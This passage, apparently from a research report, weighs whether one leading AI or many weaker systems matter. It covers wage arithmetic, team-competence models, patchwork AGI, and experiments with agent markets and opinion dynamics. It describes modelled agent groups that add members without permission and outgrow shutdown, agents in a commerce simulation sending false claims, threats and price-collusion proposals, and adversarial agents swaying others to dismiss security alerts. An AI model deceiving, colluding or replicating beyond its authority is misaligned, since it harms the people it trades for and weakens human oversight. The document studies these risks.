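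This is almost the opposite of ecological competition, because each side makes the other better off. The Lotka–Volterra equations would represent it with a negative coefficient. If the leader's effect on the follower in the earlier example were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the follower would settle at about 57, which is above its own capacity.

But the example tells people nothing about whether they could live on what they earn. If anyone can run another AI copy for $20 an hour, and the copy designs 10 gardens in that time, nobody will pay more than $2 for a design. The most a person can earn is

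*w* = *r* × *h*/*m*,

where *r* is the hourly cost of running an AI copy, *h* is the person's hourly output and *m* is the copy's. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the copy would cost $1.25 an hour after two years and the person's maximum wage would be about 12 cents. Comparative advantage would still hold, but a person who needed $5 an hour to live could not live on the wage.

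Wages could stay higher if scarce chips or energy kept AI copies expensive, or if customers preferred a human designer even when the designs were identical. If energy were scarce, though, people would also pay more for the energy they use, which would offset some of the benefit.

### When varied teams beat a more capable AI

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, combines comparative advantage with a model of how people and AI systems form companies. One of its central assumptions is that people differ in what they are bad at, while all copies of an AI model have the same gaps. Imas, Koh and Legg stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts.

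In their example, a coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A company averages its members' skills in each area and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, *x* and *y*:

competence = 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*).

This formula heavily penalises a weak area. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each area, so its competence is 5. An AI with a skill of 4 in each area has a competence of 4, more than twice that of any one coder or writer, but adding copies leaves it at 4. The human team is therefore more competent than a team of AI copies of the same size that coordinates equally well.

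Imas and colleagues include only one type of AI, but the same arithmetic shows how a weaker AI could be useful to the leader. Suppose the leader has skills of 9 and 3, for a competence of 4.5, and another AI has skills of 2 and 8, for a competence of 3.2. An equal mixture of the two has a competence of 5.5. Now suppose the leader's second skill improves from 3 to 7. Its competence alone rises to about 7.9, and adding any of the weaker AI lowers the average. The weaker system's usefulness therefore depends on gaps in the leader, and the leader's makers have every reason to fill them. (The averaging rule is crude, since a real company would give each member the work it does best.)

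Coordination matters as much as skill in this model. If *c* is the average coordination score of a company's members, the most productive size for the company is

1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

For the coders and writers, *c* is 0.75 and the best company size is 6. The best size rises to 34 when *c* is 0.95 and to 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, larger companies are always more productive, so in a large enough market one enormous AI company supplies nearly everything, even if its AI has only modest skills. Small markets can still support companies of people, because no company can sell enough there to benefit from being so large.

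The same 14 people fare very differently as the AI changes. Twelve are coders or writers, and two are coordinators, who are bad at coding and writing but help others work together. One copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and a person who doesn't work gets 0.25.

| AI in the model | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| About as good as an average person | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
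| Better than everyone at both tasks, but not at coordination | Earn 0.39 in a small market | Earn 0.48 working with AI |
| Better than everyone at everything | Still work in a small market | Lose their jobs |

Comparative advantage explains why some people keep working in the last row. But Imas and colleagues only model AI that has just reached that level, not what happens as it improves further. The result also depends on what people can get without a job. If that amount is raised from 0.25 to 1, all 12 coders and writers work at first, then lose their jobs at once when the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, although its skill of 4 is still below the human teams' competence of 5. Losing a job is less serious in this case because each of them still gets 1, as much as it costs to run an AI copy. Outside the model, somebody would have to provide that income.

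Human teams could therefore compete for a while with an AI that is better than any of their members, but this advantage would be a poor basis for long-term influence. It disappears if the AI becomes good enough in every area or if its copies learn to work together well, and copies of a program could eventually share information far more completely than people can.

### General ability in a network of lesser systems

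The most capable AI might be a network of systems. The researcher Eric Drexler proposed an early version of this idea in 2019, in his Comprehensive AI Services model. In that model, as summarised in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from a single all-purpose agent.

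Tomašev and colleagues call their version "patchwork AGI". They suggest that the full range of human mental abilities might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has that range alone. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first receives the request and asks the second to find company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to write and run code that analyses trends, then combines the results. People might also be part of such a network, doing narrow jobs that the agents assign them.

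If general ability first appeared in this way, no single system would be the leader. Making one agent safe would not make the whole network safe, and the network might cross an important threshold without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They think general ability could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way to divide work among existing agents.

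One economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper specialists that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less. But that saving seems too small to support the argument, because finding, connecting and checking a specialist also costs money. If a general model did a job for one cent and a specialist did it for 0.8 cents, a company with millions of identical jobs might switch, but most customers probably wouldn't.

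Falling costs could also support followers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing falls fourfold each year, so computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. A company that was years behind could then still do most ordinary work. They make an exception for adversarial work such as cyber-defence, where being slightly worse than an opponent can mean losing. The decisive advantage in the leader-only view is also an advantage in conflict, so a large market share for followers in ordinary work wouldn't refute that view.

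There is also some evidence against the patchwork idea. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents and most of the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. If single models continue to become more general, a network will have fewer gaps to fill.

A network of specialists could still have a leader. The agent that assigns the work decides which specialists to use, and its owner could replace them one by one. Control of that agent might therefore matter more than control of the most skilled member. The leader-only view could be true of a network with a single owner, but it would be false if the members had many owners, none of whom could take over or shut down the rest.

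### Groups that grow once they are large enough

Some populations grow only above a certain size. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in harmful water survived longer in a group than alone. If this benefit is strong enough, a small population shrinks while a large population of identical animals grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies the idea to groups of AI agents that try to add members without permission. Crawley and Tanaka proposed the model after a real incident in which agents coordinated unauthorised actions.

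They describe the growth of such a group with the equation

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*].

A group has *N* agents, and each attempt to add more takes an average time *τ*. During that time, the group loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for example because people shut them down or they run out of resources. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and if it does, it adds an average of *κ* new agents per existing agent. The group grows on average when *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

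If the agents work separately, each has the same chance of success however many others there are. The group then grows only if the individual agents are capable enough, and its size makes no difference. If they cooperate, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success rises with the group's size:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*).

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success at some tested size *N*₀, and *β* measures how much extra members help. They derive this form by treating each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work, so each doubling of the group reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. The break-even size is

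*N*\* = *N*₀[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*).

In their example, a group of 16 has a 10% chance of success, the break-even chance is 20%, and *β* is 0.035. The critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a group that shrank, but a group of 500 identical agents would grow. The critical size is extremely sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
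|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| Chance of success at size 16 rises from 10% to 15% | 90 |
| *β* doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| *β* halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Break-even chance rises from 20% to 30% | 21,000 |

The last row is encouraging, because it shows that removing unauthorised agents somewhat faster could greatly raise the threshold. But the row for a higher chance of success shows that a slightly better model could lower the threshold enough for a much smaller group to reach it. No one knows the real values. The closest data Crawley and Tanaka had came from groups of up to 16 agents doing other tasks, and many curves would fit those points.

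Several of the model's assumptions favour growth: computers and other resources never run short, large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, and extra agents always add useful work. If coordinating extra agents eventually took more work than they added, Crawley and Tanaka find that the example group might grow only while it had between about 760 and 2,600 members. If the useful work levelled off, there might be no critical size, and every group would shrink.

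The assumption that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the group's size is especially important. If success instead added a fixed number, say 100, the gains would stay at 100 while the losses grew with the group, so the group would eventually stop growing.

The equation also describes an average, which can be misleading when all the agents depend on one shared attempt. Suppose *κ* is 1, *μ* is 0.2 and the chance of success is 25%. The average group grows by 5% per attempt. But a group that succeeds once in four attempts, as expected, changes by a factor of

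1.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.92,

so it shrinks. The average grows only because a few lucky groups become very large. Most groups slightly above the critical size would therefore still decline, although many attempts by separate groups would make a lucky one more likely.

If anything like this threshold exists, a large group of follower systems could become dangerous while a few copies of a more capable leader stayed harmless. The model doesn't show that such a group could defeat the leader or hold power for long. A threshold could also threaten useful follower systems. An open-weight model needs people to maintain it, build tools for it and report its flaws, and if too few people use it, the remaining users may leave. A follower may therefore need a minimum number of users, as well as enough resources, to survive in its niche.

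### Why niches might not protect people

Today's ecosystems are the survivors of a long process in which most species died out. Their apparent stability therefore does not support the argument, sometimes made, that many AI systems would balance one another because countless species live side by side in nature. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria, hundreds of species of small fish disappeared, and the brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds. Both predators arrived suddenly from outside, which is closer to what people fear from AI than gradual competition between long-established neighbours. The objection applies much less to the Lotka–Volterra model, which predicts extinction as readily as coexistence.

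AI developers can also fill a niche much faster than evolution can. A competing species might need thousands of generations to adapt to a new food, while a company can train a small, cheap version of its best model in months. The niche for an email-sorting model on a phone might then survive but be filled by the leading company's own small model. That model would be weaker than the company's best one, but its niche would give no one outside the company any influence.

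Even if many independent AIs survived, competition among them might leave little for people. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Selection requires only that systems vary, that later systems inherit traits from earlier ones, and that some kinds leave more successors than others. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes an economy of software copies of human brains, in which competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. Such an economy could be extremely productive and still not need ordinary people.

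The speed of selection depends on how fast the AIs grow. Suppose one kind of AI starts with 99% of all resources, spends a tenth of its resources on people and reinvests the rest, while another kind reinvests everything. If full reinvestment gives 10% growth a year, the kind that helps people grows by 9% a year and keeps its majority for about 500 years. If full reinvestment doubles resources every month, the kind that helps people grows by 90% a month and loses its majority after about seven and a half years.

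This calculation assumes that helping people slows an AI's growth. At present, helping people usually speeds it, because companies run more copies of the systems that customers pay for. Selection would favour AIs that don't help people once AIs could get chips and energy without human customers, or once people had little left to spend. It could also favour systems that only appear helpful, if customers can't tell the difference. AIs that learned from one another might also drift away from human values, even if no one gained from the change.

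Unlike animals, AIs and people can foresee this process and agree to stop it. The helpful majority could tax the other AIs, restrict their access to energy or refuse to trade with them, and a singleton could ban them. They would have centuries to do so with growth of 10% a year, but with monthly doubling the majority would have to recognise the problem and act within a few years, while its share was already falling.

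## Experiments with mixed groups of AI agents

Economic and ecological models require an assumption about how much one AI system helps or harms another. Researchers can measure this effect in current systems by putting several AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each step) in the same market or discussion and varying which AI models run them. The results may soon matter outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people.

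Experiments that vary the mix of agents while keeping the rules and each model's abilities the same can show whether the mix affects the results. They can also show how much the most capable agent gains from its advantage. They can't show whether a leader could take control, because the agents had no means of shutting down their rivals, rewriting the rules or improving themselves. Most of the runs were also short, and the gaps in ability were small.

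### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that the company ran for a week in December 2025 for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

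The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People handed over the goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't find out which one until they had answered a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

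For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

This looks like a modest advantage. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% or 13% of the price per deal. Participants in the real market made about five deals each, so having Haiku for all of them would have cost a typical person roughly $13. The difference of two deals is proportionally larger, but an item offered by Opus was only about seven percentage points more likely to sell, and that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic also notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the price figures would overstate their bargaining skill.

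The advantage probably stayed small partly because trade was voluntary. A Haiku agent could turn down a bad offer, and sellers had set minimum prices. A weaker party in a conflict may be unable to refuse bad terms. The participants were also colleagues in a fairly friendly market, and companies competing for profit might exploit a weaker agent much harder.

Even a small advantage could matter in the long run if it compounded. Someone who became 2% richer relative to everyone else in each round of trading would double their relative wealth in 35 rounds. Nothing compounded in Project Deal, because everyone began with the same budget and the market closed after a week.

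The people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, though a survey of 28 people could also miss a real preference. If people can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to switch to a better one, and competition would do little to close the gap.

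Better instructions didn't make up for a worse model. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those participants had set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found a similar pattern in a more controlled market, where employees in six offices traded books. It re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

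But the book market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A more capable model might ask better questions, but it still couldn't bargain well without information about its owner's preferences.

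### Position, information and speed

The rules of a market can matter more than any difference in ability between the agents. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models in trading, bargaining and auction games. In one game, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 bargained over a price, and each knew the worst price the other could accept. When only one offer and one response were allowed, the seller took 97.3% of the gains if it made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. The agents were equally capable, so the result depended almost entirely on who went first. With six messages allowed, the seller's share was 74.5% when it started and 32.6% when it didn't.

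How much the agents knew about each other also changed which model did better. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers, all running the same model, each named a price. When the agents knew only the ranking of the others' values and costs, groups of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and groups of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 93.6%. When every agent knew the exact figures, Opus fell to 64.1% and Sonnet only to 92.0%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both sides didn't happen.

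Most of these games used copies of a single model, but Erdogan and colleagues also tested all six pairings of four different models. In auctions, full information lowered every pairing's gains by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. These are joint results, so they don't show which model in a pair did better.

More capable models can also be slower to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over supply contracts. The more capable ones created more value, but flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 2.75 for the most basic group. If each round of delay reduced a deal's value by 10%, the flagships would lose about 5% from the extra half-round. So the most capable model might not be the best agent for a contract that loses value quickly.

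The researchers set the rules in all of these games. An agent that could choose the rules would gain much more than one that only bargained well under them, so the results probably understate what a leader could do if it both ran the marketplace and traded in it.

### Specialised programs against language models

A program that only negotiates freight prices can beat a far more general system at that task. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which shippers bargain with carriers over the price of moving goods. Each shipper and carrier exchanged offers for up to 12 turns. An algorithm then matched those who had agreed on a price, so an agent could still lose a deal to a rival with better terms.

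The researchers built nine negotiating programs and later tested nine language models against three of them. OPT2 predicts the other side's next offer from the trend in that side's earlier offers and calculates the price with the best expected result. ML2 learned to imitate OPT2 from several hundred practice negotiations. R follows simple fixed rules. Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none, and the other four were inconclusive. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and another four were inconclusive.

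Two of the four wins against R don't mean much, because R lost an average of $61 per negotiation as a carrier, while an agent that made no deal scored zero. The language model DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner only about 3% of the time and still scored higher than R.

This is real evidence that a specialised niche can exist, but it says little about the best current models. The language models were older open-weight ones with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each got a single fixed set of instructions, and they ran on one workstation with a 90-second limit per response. DeepSeek-R1 70B did so badly because it kept hitting that limit. The best of the nine, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any participant on the shipper side, at $1,264 against $1,163 for R, although the difference could be chance. (The researchers work for a company that develops automated freight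 negotiation, which they disclose.)

The specialists' advantage also depended on market conditions. One of the nine programs had learned by negotiating with no rivals on its own side. As a carrier, it beat the other eight when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it found a partner only 16% of the time, compared with 62% in a balanced market. No single program led in every condition and role.

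The company with the best general model could probably fill this niche with its own program, as it could for email sorting on a phone.

### A simulated year in business

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that competed for much longer. Each simulation usually had four agents running rival vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent began with $500, bought stock, set its own prices and could email its competitors or send them money and goods. The researchers analysed 20 of these simulations, involving 13 models.

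Twelve of the models had also run the same kind of business without competitors. Nine of them earned less under competition, and average profit fell from $3,076 to $1,447. Profits fell most for the flagship models. These declines were partly predictable, since the agents had to share customers and the best performers had the most to lose. Still, the results show that a capable agent's success when working alone can be a poor guide to how well it will do among others.

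The researchers also looked for misconduct in the 2,583 emails that the agents sent one another. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude on prices. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive or collude, but 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and every simulation had some. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false claims, many about payments, and agents often made such claims without checking their own records. Where the agents' reasoning was available, it confirmed a bad intention in only 15% of flagged cases, though this is a lower bound because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning.

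Capability predicted neither which models misbehaved nor which ones they targeted. The correlation between a model's profit when alone and its rate of misaligned emails was close to zero (−0.07), and stronger agents were no more likely to send such emails to weaker ones. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a moderate effect. For example, a repeat of the analysis with a different AI model classifying the emails was compatible with anything from a halving to a two-and-a-half-fold increase in the odds of such an email per unit of the study's capability-gap measure.

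Other agents' behavior was a better predictor. If an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor, the odds that its next email to that competitor was misaligned were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Agents low on stock also sent more misaligned emails, although this link was weaker when other AI models classified the emails. These are correlations, but they suggest that a leader's conduct may depend partly on the weaker agents it deals with, which a safety test of the leader alone wouldn't detect.

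### How a stubborn minority can tip a group

Agents that can't outbargain or outthink others might still influence a group by refusing to change their minds. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose between the two. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

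Write *m* for the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures how much they favour the first opinion regardless of what others think. If *β* is above 1 and *h* is close enough to zero, the group has two stable states. It can then get stuck on the opinion it would not have chosen from an even start.

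De Marzo and colleagues call a group in that state misaligned, but they use the word in a much weaker sense than usual. It would apply to a group that ends up preferring dogs when it would normally settle on cats. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could produce such a state in groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The share was about 60% for the Gemini model they tested and 30% for the ChatGPT model.

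In the main demonstration, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50 ordinary agents running Gemma 3 27B, making up 41% of the combined group. The ordinary agents switched sides on a question about gender and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On a question about renewable energy, the same kind of group returned to its original opinion even after 225 stubborn agents, a large majority, had joined and left. In some other cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to change the group's opinion.

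The same theory predicts how many stubborn agents a group can withstand. With 50 ordinary agents and *β* = 2, it gives these approximate thresholds:

| Group's own preference (*h*) | Stubborn opponents needed to flip it | After they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | Stays flipped |
| 0.2 | 20 | Stays flipped |
| 0.3 | 27 | Returns |

A stronger preference raises the threshold, and when the preference is above about 0.27, the group also recovers by itself. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines a tipping point more strictly in its experiments, as the smallest share of committed agents that flips a group in at least half of the runs.

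The stubborn agents needed no ability, since a few lines of code can repeat an opinion. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, so they may not be safer either. This is a problem for the assumption that weaker systems can be left out of models of long-run outcomes. But the agents saw no evidence, had nothing at stake and couldn't ask anyone for reasons. An agent that had to act on its opinion, and could check it, might be much harder to sway.

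### When a group recovers

In another experiment, the groups did recover. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to pass a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in pairs, earned points for making the same choice and remembered their last five meetings. The researchers then replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

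They could predict the effect before the attack. From a period with no adversaries, they measured how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert after seeing zero, one, two or more dismissals in its last five meetings. If honest agents dismiss with probability *m* and *k* of the 12 agents are adversaries, the share of dismissals an agent sees is about

((12 − *k*)*m* + *k*)/12.

The forecast is the value of *m* that reproduces itself when agents respond to that share.

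| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The errors are all below one percentage point, but the rates don't vary much. The researchers note that guessing 65% every time would also have met their target of being within five points. The method worked less well when adversaries used persuasion. In a test with an explicit rule against dismissal, adversaries that gave reasons raised the dismissal rate, and the forecast missed by about four points. Still, the main result is encouraging, because an operator could estimate a group's weakness from its ordinary records without attacking it. The same measurements predicted results for groups of 24 and 48 to within five points.

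When the researchers replaced the adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, the group's average behaviour returned close to its original level. De Marzo and colleagues found a lasting change, but the two results are consistent if some groups have two stable states and others have one. Magistrali and Shani's measurements suggest that their group had only one. De Marzo and colleagues also found no lasting misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question that had produced it in Gemma. However, in all four runs where the researchers removed the adversaries without replacing them, the remaining agents later went through another period of mostly dismissing the alert.

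A committed minority can also block agreement while barely shifting the average opinion. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but with one small model, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. With two other models, it fell from 91.4% to 70.4% and from 100% to 83.3%. Such a minority would be an obstacle for a leading AI system that needs others to cooperate, unless the leader could disconnect the stubborn agents.

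### Larger groups and the values of a model

A group of identical agents can also reverse its members' preferences without any adversaries. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of 2 to about 10,000 agents. The agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words, gaining points if the words matched and losing points if they didn't. To simulate such large groups, the researchers recorded how each of four language models responded to every possible memory of its last five meetings, then drew the agents' choices from those records.

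As the groups grew, the results became more predictable. With the words "White" and "African", single agents running GPT-4o had no clear preference. Groups settled on "African" 62.6% of the time at the smallest size shown, then 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the size increased. The size at which the result became certain varied enormously, from two agents for one model and word pair to about 10,000 for another. (This is a different kind of threshold from the one in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where a group must reach a certain size before it can grow.)

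Sometimes the group's choice was the opposite of the individual's. A single agent running Llama 3.1 70B preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents running any of the four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

The choices were trivial and each group used only one model, so the experiment can't show how weaker systems would affect a stronger one. But it complicates the leader-only view, which depends on the leading system having definite values. If that system runs as thousands of interacting copies, the values that prevail might not be the ones developers find when they test a single copy. Large groups are predictable, which would help developers, provided they test groups as large as the ones they plan to deploy. But if the copies share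 the same flaws, their agreement would be weak evidence that they had chosen well.

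## Measurements of the gap and of what weaker systems do

In those experiments, researchers chose which models to put together, but outside them the gap between the leading system and weaker ones depends on what companies build and release. Several groups now measure this gap. Most compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

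### How testers turn scores into months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts old and new models on one scale. For a given open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all public models with 368.

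The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later, although neither model had changed. If no open-weight model overtook it for 90 days after its release, the lag would reach 154 days and average 109 over that period. Lags are often reported for the day of release, which makes open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

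The distance from the leading company to the second is much shorter. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. This three-point gap is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points in early 2026, which it equated with four months. But OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about the same number of points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At these two rates, three points correspond to between six weeks and three months.

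Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November, but three companies had been nearly level only weeks before. All three are American, so the view that only the leader matters currently has better support if "leader" means a country than if it means a company. Even so, the United States leads the best Chinese open-weight model by only a few months on general tests.

### Why the gap depends on the task

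Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index made up of security tests. In October, the best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. That put it between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162 points). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, and an error of two or three points could move the estimate by a month.

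The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and on longer simulated attacks. One simulation has 32 steps across a corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks. On the 32-step simulation, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

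Several groups have measured other abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which use private questions.

| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
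|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
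| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Long tasks may widen the gap because small differences in reliability compound at each step. If a leader completed each of 32 steps 99% of the time and a follower 97%, the leader would finish all 32 in about 72% of attempts and the follower in about 38%. AISI treats its long simulations as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a plan.

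The difference between public and private benchmarks has a less flattering explanation. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and followers, who need good scores to attract attention, may do more of this. The private benchmarks may also happen to test skills that open-weight models lack. In either case, a lag of three months on a well-known index probably understates how far behind a follower is on unfamiliar work. In Epoch AI's trial of 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which Mantell and Stewart describe, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined jobs. (No model, open or closed, reliably met the organisation's standards.)

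Closed developers might also improve faster at their customers' daily work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they could train models directly on users' feedback. A company that publishes its weights and lets others run them sees much less of that feedback.

### Whether followers are catching up

The lag of open-weight models has changed a lot in two years. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for the later DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models it tracks were better than every earlier one, so the lag depends on a small share of releases. DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, was only 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, which uses a different index.

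Extrapolating from such a series is risky. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. He didn't take the prediction seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

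Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in a similar way. The length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and closed models can now complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But small errors in either doubling time would change that estimate a great deal, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, has an interest in the result.

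In cybersecurity, the lag fell and then levelled off. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has "broadly held" since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulations, though neither completed the hardest one. Closed models had made unusually large advances in the spring, so followers had to improve quickly to stay the same number of months behind.

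### Models that nobody outside can test

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, and companies usually have better ones in private. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score before they released a model with that score. The real gap between two developers is

public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay,

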